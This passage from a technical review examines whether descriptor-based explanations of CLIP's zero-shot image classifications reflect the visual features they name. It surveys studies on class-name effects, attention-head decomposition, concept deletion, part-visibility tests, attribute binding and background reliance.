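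In another experiment, they set the weight of the name to zero, and the selected phrases still reach 50.16% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.65% for a language model's lists. This comparison overstates the difference, because the names have already narrowed the choice to three classes for the selected phrases. Phrases assigned at random scored 0.08%, which is about chance for 1,000 classes, so the other methods evidently had to choose among all of them. If the right class were on the shortlist for 80% of images, a random choice from the three would be right 27% of the time.

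The selected phrases clearly beat that, but they do worse than the name at the same task. Taking CLIP's first choice by name gives 61.87% accuracy on ImageNet, while using the phrases to choose among its top three gives 50.16%. The name also does better on the birds (51.69% against 41.53%) and the flowers (62.81% against 51.52%). The two are equal on the textures, and the phrases do slightly better on the satellite images. Textures and land use may be easier to describe in a few words than a species of bird.

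Ma and colleagues also put the class names back in the prompts and used only the highest score for each class, so that averaging couldn't contribute. This didn't improve accuracy with GPT-3's lists. With the selected phrases, however, accuracy was higher than with ordinary averaging over GPT-3's lists on five of seven datasets, including the birds (55.62% against 52.47%) but not ImageNet.

Many of the phrases these classifiers print would be sensible reasons for a label, but others would not. For one bird photograph, the Bay-breasted Warbler gets "chestnut-colored flanks", which is sensible. But a Bengal, a short-haired cat, gets "thick, fluffy coat" and "bushy eyebrows and beard". "Ballroom" gets "skaters wearing figure skates", and "English cocker spaniel" gets both "small ears" and "long, droopy ears". These phrases help because their embeddings lie in a useful direction, regardless of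 what the phrases mean to a reader.

Some descriptive phrases also contain the class name. Those for "ski slope", for example, include "ski slopes". Gare and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to explain labels by attributes report accuracy without class names. This would reveal classifiers that work only because of the name. Researchers would first have to remove class names from the phrases themselves, as Gare and colleagues did. Even then, high accuracy would not show that the phrases describe the images.

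### Classes that CLIP doesn't know by name

Name-free descriptors help most when CLIP hasn't learned what the class name refers to. Menon and Vondrick searched for pictures they had added of Wordle and the ship Ever Given. Name-free descriptors found all of them, while the names found almost none. Searching for "Wordle game" returned pictures of keyboards. The one picture of the ship found by name showed the name written on the hull, which CLIP can read.

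This is evidence, though very limited, that descriptors can identify something without help from a known name. There were only two classes, both visually distinctive, and the task was to find a few pictures in a collection, which is easier than choosing among 1,000 labels for every picture. The number of pictures is also uncertain. Menon and Vondrick write that they added five for each class, but they also mention "the rest of the nine" ships that CLIP missed, and one hit in five would be 20%, not the 10% they report. Ten pictures of the ship would fit both the nine misses and the 10%.

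Results were weaker in larger tests with unfamiliar names. With scientific names for the birds, descriptors raised accuracy only from 5.95% to 7.66%. Gare and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on iNaturalist was 3% with scientific names such as "Cristidiscoidea" and 7.25% when phrases selected using images replaced the names. Their pool of about 600 attributes was mostly suited to describing people, so a better vocabulary might raise accuracy further.

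A rare name can still be informative. "Black and gold garden spider" occurred only 82 times in the captions that Vogel and colleagues searched, yet OpenCLIP recognised 90% of the spiders. They suggest that the descriptive name helps. If they are right, the model was using something very like a descriptor, and these experiments distinguish names from descriptions too sharply.

### Larger and newer models

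The pattern also appears in another version of CLIP and in ALIGN, a vision-language model from Google. Ma and colleagues repeated their test on CLIP ViT-L/14 with phrases written to separate commonly confused classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 73.43% with the name alone, 73.57% with the language model's lists, 73.07% with randomly assigned phrases and 74.61% with selected phrases. The corresponding figures for ALIGN were 59.83%, 59.87%, 59.83% and 60.26%. On the bird dataset, ALIGN did slightly worse with the language model's lists (37.25%) than with names alone (37.54%), but reached 40.32% with selected phrases.

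Both models date from 2021. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) measured zero-shot accuracies of 83 to 85% on ImageNet for newer models such as SigLIP, well above the original CLIP. A model that recognises more classes by name may gain less from descriptors, but it may also represent phrases better and so lose less accuracy when the name is missing. The name-removal experiments above used CLIP, OpenCLIP, FLAVA and ALIGN, so their exact figures may not hold for newer models.

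### What the accuracy gain is evidence for

Descriptors raise CLIP's accuracy a little. We would expect this whether CLIP checks for the features they name or they only act as filler that puts the class name in several different sentences. WaffleCLIP confirms that filler has an effect of the same size. The average gain is therefore no reason to prefer the first explanation, and Menon and Vondrick can't use it to support the reasons in their charts.

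Descriptors and random words may give different reasons even though they give the same accuracy. Two classifiers that each label 59 of 100 photographs correctly could have as few as 18 of those correct answers in common. The label changes that Roth and colleagues counted show that the real descriptors affect the labels of some images in ways that random text doesn't. Similarly, although accuracy on the birds fell by only 0.9 points, more than 1% of the labels may have changed, because gains on some photographs could offset losses on others.

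Visible features still matter, even though the class name influences the label. The score for "tiger" depends on the photograph, and stripes may well raise it. Gare and colleagues collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a yellow aubergine. With class names alone, CLIP's accuracy fell from 81.02% on ordinary pictures to 51.25% on these, and it often predicted a class that matched the colour, such as "lemon". Some of the pictures were drawings, so colour may not explain the whole drop, but CLIP evidently used colour even though no prompt mentioned it.

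A tiger's stripes could therefore affect its label through the word "tiger", which appears in every prompt. They would then raise the bars for "claws" and "long tail" as well, so the height of the "stripes" bar would not measure their contribution, even if the chart correctly listed stripes as a feature that mattered.

For a single photograph, a user can check whether the descriptors made a difference by scoring the class names alone. If the label stays the same, the classifier didn't need the descriptors to reach it. If the label changes, the user also needs to try several sets of random words in place of the descriptors. For the airliner that plain CLIP labeled an albatross, "airliner" might score highest with random words too. The aircraft features in the chart would then be true of the picture, but they would not have corrected the mistake.

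## What the image encoder computes before any descriptor is consulted

CLIP's image encoder receives only a photograph, which it turns into one embedding, v. The program then computes each descriptor's score as the dot product of v with the descriptor's text embedding. Because v does not depend on the descriptors, a user could store the embedding of a tiger photograph today, think of the phrase "dark stripes" next year, and compute the phrase's score without running the image encoder again.

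No step in the image encoder checks the photograph against a list of descriptors. The "stripes" score is a readout, a number that a fixed formula computes from the embedding after the encoder has produced it. Menon and Vondrick nevertheless write as though the classifier looks for features, for instance when they say that the model "saw" the tiger's stripes.

A descriptor's score can still reflect something the encoder computed. Captions in CLIP's training data mention stripes, so training may have produced an encoder that detects stripes and represents them as a direction in the embedding space. The score for "stripes" measures what the encoder detected if the text embedding points in that direction, but it is misleading if the text embedding points towards something that usually accompanies stripes, such as savannah grass.

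### Readable information and used information

Probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a property from a network's internal values, have the same problem. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the property, or later parts of the network may never use the information. A descriptor works like a probe whose direction comes from the text encoder instead of from labelled examples.

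*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of unused information. A network adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, and a third holds k, but the output copies only the unit with the full sum. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit doesn't change the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found similar mismatches in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. They ran the network on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then transplanted internal vectors from one run into the other. In the middle layers, transplanting the vector at the position of the remaining shape changed the count from 1 to 2, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count from such positions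 with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting the vectors no longer changed the answer.

Descriptor scores are less likely to reflect information that the classifier doesn't use. The classifier computes them from the final embedding, so no later layer can discard the information, and averages them into the class score. A score can still respond to something correlated with its descriptor, as the zebra classifier's "stripes" score did to grass.

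Some evidence suggests that CLIP's embeddings represent the objects in a picture as separable parts. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) took embeddings of scenes with two objects, subtracted the vector for one object and added the vector for another. In most settings, the edited embedding behaved like the embedding of a scene containing the new object. In some tests, the object vectors came from images of single objects. These results support the idea that the embedding has a direction for an object, but the text embedding of a phrase may not point the same way.

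### Splitting a score among heads and patches

Another way to find out what a score reflects is to trace it back into the image encoder. For versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, the score of image I with text T splits into a sum:

S(I, T) = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε, where the sum runs over all image positions i, layers l and attention heads h.

The transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. It adds a class token, which contains nothing from the image at first and becomes the image embedding at the end. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the token's current value, so the final class token is its starting value plus everything the attention blocks and MLPs added. A matrix P then maps the final class token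 into the space that images and texts share.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Head h in layer l multiplies token i by a matrix and adds the result to the class token, with a weight that depends on the image. After the mapping P, this addition is a vector m(i, l, h) in the shared space. Its dot product with the text embedding t is A(i, l, h), the amount that this head contributes to the score from this position. The remainder is

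ε = P z₀·t + Σ P MLP(l)·t,

where z₀ is the starting value of the class token and MLP(l) is what the MLP in layer l adds to it. The encoder also rescales the class token before applying P, and CLIP scales the embedding to length 1. For any one image these steps multiply or shift the terms by fixed amounts, so the split stays exact.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced this analysis of CLIP. The version with ε comes from *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025). ViT-L/14, the largest vision transformer OpenAI released for CLIP, has 24 layers with 16 heads each. At its usual image size it has 257 tokens, so the sum has 98,688 terms for every descriptor.

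Menon and Vondrick's chart splits the class score by phrase, while this analysis splits it by parts of the image encoder's computation. The two can be combined because each bar in the chart is a sum over heads and positions. Combining them might have exposed the fault in the zebra example, where the "stripes" score fell from 31 to 25 when the grass disappeared, so a user might have found that about 6 of its points came from heads that respond to location and almost none from heads that respond to texture.

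### What the heads contribute

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a component's contribution on each image with its average over the ImageNet validation images. Doing this to all the MLPs together lowered ImageNet accuracy by only one to three points, for example from 75.25% to 74.12% on an open-source ViT-L/14. Replacing every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. Most of the direct contributions that separate the classes therefore come from the last four attention layers. ε may still be far from zero for a given bar, since the replacement keeps ε's average value.

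They then looked for sentences that describe each of the 64 heads in those four layers. Their algorithm starts with 3,498 sentences, mostly general image descriptions from ChatGPT. It picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that direction and repeats. For one head, the top sentences were about colours, and for others they were about shapes, textures, places or the number of objects.

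With 60 sentences per head and everything else averaged out, accuracy was still 72.77%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each head in this network uses only 64 numbers internally, so 60 directions cover nearly everything it can output. The ChatGPT sentences also gave higher accuracy than single common words or random directions for every number of directions tested, which is stronger evidence.

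Matching sentences to a head's output tests only how well they describe it, but Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether the heads affect CLIP's classifications. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. CLIP often misclassifies the bird when the background doesn't match. The researchers picked out the heads whose sentences were about places and replaced each head's contribution with its average. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

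| Change to the image encoder | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads averaged out (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads averaged out | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

On ViT-L/14, random heads account for 10 points of the 25-point gain, and choosing location heads accounts for the other 15. This is good evidence that the background influenced the labels through those heads. The experiment used class names without descriptors, but a descriptor classifier would use the same embedding, so the background could raise or lower the bars for a bird's beak and feathers even though the chart would have no bar for the background.

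### What the split leaves out

The sum includes only what each component adds directly to the class token. An early layer can add almost nothing directly and still determine the input to the late heads. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured how individual MLP neurons affect the embedding through later attention heads. These effects were significant for neurons in the late MLP layers, though each of these neurons mattered for less than 2% of images. A small drop in accuracy after replacing the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages therefore doesn't show that the encoder could work without the MLPs.

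The position i can also mislead, because by the last few layers a token contains information from all over the image. A large contribution from the token at the tiger's flank need not come from the pixels there. In Huang and Chang's counting network, the token at one shape's position affected the count of all the shapes. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that some tokens in vision transformers store information about the whole image, and filter out these tokens because their positions mean little.

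Even so, maps of the contributions often match the object. When Gandelsman and colleagues used them to separate the named object from its background, they classified 75.21% of pixels correctly, against 70.27% for the best of six other methods. They used class names in this test, so the result doesn't show that the map for a descriptor such as "stripes" falls on the stripes.

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head has a clear role. Some heads even make CLIP worse at a given task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads of a mid-sized CLIP one at a time and found that this could improve image–text retrieval by up to 1.2%. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that in versions of CLIP built on ResNets, a different type of network, the few heads that feed the embedding each encode several concepts.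 A list of head contributions would be harder to read as a list of features in these models.

### Deleting a direction and editing the photograph

A more direct test of a descriptor is to delete its direction from the embedding and see whether the label changes. If t is the text embedding for "stripes", the simplest deletion is

v′ = v − (v·t)t.

The new "stripes" score, v′·t, is exactly zero. For any other phrase with embedding u, the score becomes

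v′·u = v·u − (v·t)(t·u).

Other scores therefore change too, by an amount that depends on how similar the two phrases are. CLIP's text embeddings are all fairly similar, with an average similarity of 0.69 between different phrases in one set of 4,751 concept phrases. Suppose a photograph scores 0.20 for both "stripes" and "long tail", and the two phrases have this average similarity. Deleting "stripes" lowers the "long tail" score to 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.69 = 0.062, although the tail hasn't changed.

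Researchers now expect such deletions to remove all the information about the target property and leave unrelated information alone, a standard that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises. The simple deletion of "stripes" clearly fails the second condition and may fail the first, since the embedding could also record stripes in other directions. The resulting embedding is also unnatural because it scores zero for "stripes". CLIP would give a photograph of a plain horse a higher score, since even phrases that fit a photograph badly usually score well above zero.

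*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses better methods of deletion. It first subtracts the average embedding, which removes much of what all phrases share, and compares three ways of erasing concepts. It searches for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a label when all the others are erased, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the label. The classifiers it tests include zero-shot CLIP, with a vocabulary of 150 concepts.

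This does test causation, because the classifier's last step runs again on the altered embedding. But the results depend heavily on the erasure method. For pictures that CLIP correctly labelled "frog", the same search found an average of 1,712 sufficient sets per picture with one method and 27 with another. Some of the concepts also make no sense as features. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the most common explanations for satellite pictures labelled "annual crop", and one common set for "ship" was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

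Satellite pictures of farmland contain no fairies, so deleting the "fairy" direction can't remove a fairy from the picture. The direction must overlap with something else that affects the label. The same could be true of "stripes" in a photograph of a tiger, but this would be much harder to notice because the tiger has stripes. Removing a feature from the picture requires editing the pixels and running the image encoder again, as in the tests of whether scores change with what is in the picture.

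### Explaining CLIP's own labels through concepts

Some recent methods explain the label that ordinary CLIP gives from class names, without adding descriptors to the prompts. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, call their method EZPC. They take concept phrases such as "has feathers" and give each one a direction aⱼ in the embedding space. If t is the embedding of a class name, the new class score is

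Σⱼ (v·aⱼ)(t·aⱼ).

A concept contributes a lot to the score when it fits both the photograph and the class name. The ten largest terms form the explanation. Ozdemir and colleagues call it faithful "by construction" because the terms add up to the score, which is the same argument as before applied to a different sum.

The directions start as the text embeddings of the phrases, but these don't work without training. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, the untrained method correctly classified 1.3% of images from the classes available for training and none from new classes. Training therefore moves the directions so that the new scores approximate CLIP's, with a penalty for moving too far from the phrases. A weight λ balances these two aims. At λ = 100, accuracy is slightly higher than at the usual setting of 1, but unrelated concepts appear among the top ten.

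The result is a second classifier that usually agrees with CLIP. According to the supplement to *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, the two gave the same label for 92.9% of images with 100 ImageNet classes, but for only 72.4% with all 1,000. Rudin's objection to imitation models applies here, because for more than a quarter of images in the 1,000-class test, the explanation is for a label that CLIP didn't give.

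The trained directions may also have lost some of their meaning. On average, a trained direction has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the text embedding of its own phrase, while two different phrases in the same set have a similarity of 0.69. Ozdemir and colleagues take the 0.65 as evidence that the meaning survives, but it doesn't show that a direction still belongs to its own phrase rather than another.

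To test for causal influence, they subtracted the largest terms from the score and counted how often the label changed:

| Terms subtracted | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Largest one | 5.9% |
| Largest three | 9.9% |
| Largest five | 13.2% |
| Largest ten | 16.9% |
| Ten at random | 1.4% |

The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the concepts are "causally used by CLIP for decision making", because it only subtracts terms from EZPC's own sum and doesn't change the photograph or CLIP. Removing the largest terms is bound to lower the sum more than removing random ones. Shuffling the phrases among the trained directions would also leave the results unchanged, so the test provides no evidence that the phrases correctly name their directions.

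The table shows that the explanation covers little of the decision. Removing all ten concepts that a user would see left the label unchanged in 83.1% of cases. An average image has 490 concepts with a contribution above 0.01, so the ten largest leave most of the score unexplained.

Each term also depends on the class name, so a concept can rank high because it suits the name. Ozdemir and colleagues report that "a hammock" and "a paddleboard" were among the top concepts for a picture labelled "sea" that showed neither. For the class "cardinal", a red bird, the top concepts included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

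### Concepts shared by the two encoders

An earlier method compares what the two encoders associate with a label. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, divide the main object in a photograph into parts. They draw a red circle around each part or blur everything else, then find the best-matching phrase among 4,229 descriptors. Separately, they take the descriptors whose text embeddings are closest to that of the predicted class name. Phrases on both lists are the concepts the encoders share. For a cello, these included "strings stretched across the head" and "a sound hole".

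They measure the overlap with mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. They remove the image's phrases one at a time, starting with the most important, and record how quickly the mutual information falls. A slower fall gives a larger area under the curve. Across seven vision transformers, the area was 3.61 for the least accurate model (61.66% on ImageNet) and 4.62 for the most accurate (76.24%). Across different designs, a more accurate model doesn't always have a larger area. A ConvNeXt model with 71.22% accuracy had an area of 3.19, slightly below the 3.23 of a ResNet with 58.42%.

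This analysis measures fit. Removing a phrase from a list doesn't make CLIP run again, so the embedding and the label stay the same. The class-name list would also be the same for every photograph labelled "cello", so it can't explain what was special about one of them. Sammani and Deligiannis ran deletion tests on their image parts and scored better than three other methods (2.42 against 2.92 to 3.15; lower is better). As usually defined, such tests remove regions of the image, so they test the regions and not the phrases attached to them.

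### Refitting CLIP's similarities to another classifier

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP's similarities only as a starting point for explaining a separate classifier, such as a ResNet trained on ImageNet. In its method, language-anchored decomposition, a language model writes 25 phrases for each class, and CLIP scores each phrase at every point of a grid on the image, again using a red circle. The scores form a table of similarities, S. The method keeps S fixed and fits a non-negative matrix W so that SWᵀ is as close as possible to the classifier's internal activations at the same points. W gives each phrase a direction in the classifier's activation space.

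For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and calculates new concept scores from the classifier's activations. A phrase with a high CLIP similarity can still score low if its direction doesn't help reproduce what the classifier computed. The concept scores are therefore closer than descriptor scores to the computation they are meant to explain.

The deletion test is also stronger than EZPC's, because it removes concepts from the activations and runs the classifier's last layer on what is left. A higher deletion score means that removing the top concepts did more damage to the prediction. On ImageNet, the method's deletion score was 0.902, but only 0.507 when Akash and colleagues let it learn the concept scores freely instead of starting from CLIP's. FACE, a rival method that doesn't name its concepts, scored 0.939.

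These results show that the directions matter to the classifier's output. They don't confirm that the names are correct, since relabelling the columns of S would leave every score unchanged. The test also doesn't remove anything from the image. On photographs of skin lesions, the deletion score was only 0.418, and the maps for phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly fell on the edge of the lesion and the skin around it. Akash and colleagues conclude that the evidence the classifier relied on inside the lesion was largely untouched.

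The method also failed on a vision transformer, the type of network in many versions of CLIP. It reconstructed the activations well, but the deletion score was 0.02. The classifier predicts the label from the class token, which the test left intact, so removing concepts from the other tokens barely affected the label. Akash and colleagues therefore don't consider this score comparable with the others. The maps were also poor. The one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile.

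## Whether a descriptor score detects the feature it names

Menon and Vondrick predict that if an image belongs to a class but does not show one of the class's descriptors, "that descriptor is activated less". The meaning claim requires the same result, which can be checked with photographs. A photograph of an oriole with its tail out of view should score lower for "long tail" than one that shows the tail.

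### The same class with and without the part

Kazmierczak and colleagues ran this comparison in 2025. For each test they chose a class, a part typical of that class, and a second class that lacks the part. One test used the orchard oriole, "long tail" and the least auklet, a small seabird. They collected three sets of photographs: orioles with the tail visible, orioles without a visible tail, and auklets. CLIP then scored every photograph against the name of the part, with no class name in the text.

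The tests used ten such combinations from CUB, ten from ImageNet and nine from MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. The ImageNet combinations included the wheels of a Model T, with turnstiles as the second class, and the dial of an analogue clock, with goldfish as the second class. The table gives the average scores. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the photographs without the part had the higher average.

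| Photographs | CUB | ImageNet | MonumAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class with the part visible | 15.58 | 19.35 | 18.16 |
| Same class, part not visible | 15.61 | 19.18 | 18.09 |
| Other class, without the part | 12.73 | 14.82 | 16.71 |
| Failure rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The scores in the first two rows are almost equal, and the score drops sharply only when the class changes. A score that detected the part would be high in the first row and low in the next two. On ImageNet, the average falls by 0.17 when the part is missing and by a further 4.36 when the class is different, about 25 times as much. On CUB, the average rises by 0.03 when the part is missing. The score for "long tail" therefore depends much more on whether the bird looks like an oriole than on whether its tail is in the picture.

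Kazmierczak and colleagues also calculated the AUC, here the probability that CLIP scores a random photograph with the part higher than a random photograph of the same class without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.485 on CUB, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.550 on MonumAI.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Parts are often out of view because the photograph is a close-up, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that close-ups tend to raise CLIP's scores, which could hide a real effect of the part. On CUB, an automatic object detector, Grounding DINO, sorted the photographs by whether they showed the part. Whenever it missed a visible tail, the photograph went into the wrong set and brought the two averages closer together. But the gap is also small on ImageNet and MonumAI, which have separate part annotations. The failure rates are very rough, since four failures in ten are compatible with a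 true rate between about 12% and 74% if each combination counts as one case. The contrast between the effect of the part and the effect of the class is better evidence, because it appears in all three collections.

Menon and Vondrick's prompts also contain the class name, which these tests left out. Adding "oriole" to every text would probably make the scores follow the class even more closely.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested concept scores on computer-drawn shapes, such as a red striped square on a white background, where the true colour, shape and texture are known. Concept scores trained to imitate CLIP's similarities were right only 56% of the time. Scores trained on the true labels, with 25% of them flipped at random, were right 98% of the time. Random mistakes cancel out in training, but CLIP's mistakes are systematic. Their example of a systematic mistake is a model that reports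 a boat whenever it detects water. The drawings have no scenery, so misleading backgrounds can't explain the 56%. The drawings also look little like the photographs CLIP learned from, so CLIP may do better on ordinary pictures.

### A repair and its cost

Kazmierczak and colleagues call the problem concept hallucination and propose a fix that leaves CLIP unchanged. Their method, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), first divides a score among attention heads and image positions, then gives more weight to the heads that tend to respond where the named part is.

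After smoothing each head's map of contributions to filter out the whole-image tokens, it compares the maps with masks that mark the true location of a part, using one randomly chosen part from each training image. The overlap, IoU, is the area that the map and the mask share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Each head gets the weight

w = average of (1 − exp(−α · IoU)),

where α is a positive constant. A head whose map never overlaps the part gets a weight of zero, and more overlap brings the weight closer to one. The new "object" score adds up all the smoothed maps, each multiplied by its head's weight. CHILI treats the remaining share of each map, 1 − w, as context and discards it.

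To measure the cost, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained one concept bottleneck model on CLIP's ordinary scores and another on the object scores.

| | CUB | ImageNet | MonumAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the part, ordinary score | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.550 |
| AUC for the part, CHILI | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| Classification accuracy, ordinary score | 65.05% | 73.55% | 74.67% |
| Classification accuracy, CHILI | 64.90% | 72.80% | 74.34% |

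The repair lowers accuracy by less than one point, but it helps only a little. Even on ImageNet, where it helps most, a photograph with the part scores higher than one without it only about 60% of the time. On CUB, an earlier method called locate-then-correct does equally well (0.532). One likely reason the repair helps so little is that each head has the same weight for every part and every photograph, and the object score still includes the head's response to the entire image. Even a head that usually responds in the right place therefore adds its responses elsewhere in the image to the score.

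Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that signals from the object dominate the decision on CUB, which would explain why accuracy there hardly fell. That may be right if "the object" means the whole bird, but the scores barely depend on whether the named part is visible (AUC 0.533).

Ozdemir and colleagues report a result that looks more favourable, from heatmaps they drew on bird photographs for concepts in EZPC, their method for explaining CLIP's labels. For the indigo bunting, they chose "a blue-gray body" as a concept that fits and "a red face" as one that doesn't. The maps for fitting concepts consistently fell on the bird, while the others almost never overlapped it. However, a map passed if it highlighted any part of the bird, so a map for a beak could have passed by highlighting the tail. The concept that didn't fit was also false of the whole species, so the test resembles Kazmierczak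 and colleagues' comparison between classes, in which CLIP's scores did differ.

### High scores for texts that describe nothing visible

Menon and Vondrick found a case in which the score responded to the wrong sense of a word. The text "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" retrieved jaguars, but stock photos of jaguars scored higher than photos of stocky jaguars. The effect was strongest when the word "stock" appeared in the picture, because CLIP can recognize text in images. A user who saw a high score for "a large, stocky cat" would assume that it referred to the animal's build.

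The paper lists the jaguar case with the Chow Chows that scored high for a lion's golden fur. The golden fur descriptor was true of the dogs' coats, but the jaguar score depended on something its descriptor doesn't mention.

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, searched for the texts that vision-language models score highest, to see whether those texts describe what things look like. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Mistral-7B, to write descriptions of classes. A description earned a higher reward the more similar it was, on average, to photographs of its class. A penalty for drifting too far from the original Mistral-7B kept the text readable. The trained model then wrote 25 descriptions of each class.

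ChatGPT classified the descriptions in two steps. The first separated descriptions that gave any information about the class from those that gave none, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" a flower. The second separated the informative descriptions by whether any of their information concerned visible appearance. ChatGPT's labels matched a manual check 86.3% of the time in the first step and 88.1% in the second. The table shows the results for CLIP, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

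| Dataset | Informative descriptions | Share of these that mention appearance | Share of all descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 83.5% | 64.0% | 53% |
| Pets | 61.7% | 54.8% | 34% |
| Flowers | 55.3% | 36.3% | 20% |
| Dog breeds | 49.0% | 33.5% | 16% |
| Aircraft | 57.8% | 10.2% | 6% |

Only one in five flower descriptions mentions anything visible. Many of the others give the plant's family or where it grows. On flowers, CLIP was more accurate with informative descriptions that leave out appearance (73.54%) than with those that include it (66.92%). On birds, it was more accurate with the descriptions that include appearance (53.40%, against 50.36% without).

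CLIP may still be able to recognise petals. The search was limited to texts that Mistral could write, and Mistral may write a lot about habitats whatever the reward. But when Esfandiarpoor and colleagues weakened the penalty, so that similarity to the photographs counted for more, the share of informative descriptions fell in most cases. The vision-language models must therefore be responsible for at least some of the uninformative text.

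With SigLIP, a newer model from Google, most of the high-scoring texts were uninformative on all six datasets. Adding "Click to enlarge." to "A photo of a {class name}." raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.23% to 78.24%, but lowered CLIP's slightly, from 58.52% to 58.26%. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training captions often contained such phrases. A text can evidently score high for a photograph because its words often accompany similar pictures online, even if it describes nothing in them. A descriptor like "long tail" could score high for the same reason.

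### Attributes attached to the wrong object

Many descriptors combine an attribute with a part, like "black wingtips" or "white belly". To detect black wingtips, a model has to link the color to the wingtips, not just detect wingtips and something black in the picture. CLIP is bad at this, which researchers call attribute binding.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports a test in which CLIP was given a picture of a red square and a green circle, along with the text "a green square". CLIP's attention was split between the two shapes, each of which matches half of the phrase. It did better with plain objects. For "a dog", it focused mostly on the dog, even though the dog was partly behind a flower pot. Descriptors that name a whole object, like the stop sign on a school bus, might therefore work better than those that give the colour of a part.

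*ABE-CLIP* (2025) attributes the problem to CLIP matching the entire image to the entire description, with no step that links a phrase to a region. The effect shows in Winoground, a test described in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), where a model must match two images to two captions made of the same words in different orders. Models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance. A bird with a white back and a dark belly could therefore score almost as high for "white belly" as a bird whose belly is white.

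The main problem may be a mismatch between the image and text encoders, rather than the image encoder itself. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* notes that probes can often recover which attributes belong to which object from both CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings. But the two encoders represent this information in ways that don't match, so a descriptor score, which compares an image embedding with a text embedding, can miss information that both contain.

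Newer models are better at attribute binding. *Auto-Comp* (2026) tested it with automatically generated images and found that SigLIP models consistently outperformed those trained with CLIP's objective. But placing the objects in a realistic scene almost always made it harder for the models to match colours to objects. With two objects, the most common mistake was swapping their colours (46.9% of errors). *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) trained a SigLIP model further on the separate phrases within captions. For "black sweater", the new model paid much less attention to a sign in the background, while its attention to most of the sweater stayed high or increased. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* also trained small models from scratch on scenes with several objects, and they learned to bind attributes in new combinations when the training data covered enough cases. The weakness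 is therefore not inherent in comparing two embeddings. But a model with good binding could still give "long tail" a high score when the tail is out of view.

### Scores that respond to the setting

A descriptor's score can also depend on the scene around the thing it names. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that looks for the visual attributes a model relies on. The program found that CLIP's score for "teacher" depends on a classroom setting. Generated images scored 0.22 on average with the setting and 0.17 without it. For real photographs, the scores were 0.25 and 0.23, so generated images may exaggerate the effect.

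*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) measures how often the background causes CLIP's mistakes. The method groups similar patches of an image, blocks each group in turn from passing information to the class token, and records how far the similarity to the predicted class falls. A mistake counts as background-driven if the regions that mattered lie mostly in the background.

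They also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.78 points. Three classes lost more than 50 points, while a few lost almost nothing. Only 15.6% of the mistakes on the edited images were background-driven, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet images. Far more were confusions between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape. Shrinking the objects raised the background-driven share to 33.9%.

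These figures include only mistakes, but a correct label can also come from the background. In one example, CLIP relied on the water to correctly label a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams. The tests used class names without descriptors, but the background could affect descriptor scores too, as with the Waterbirds photographs.

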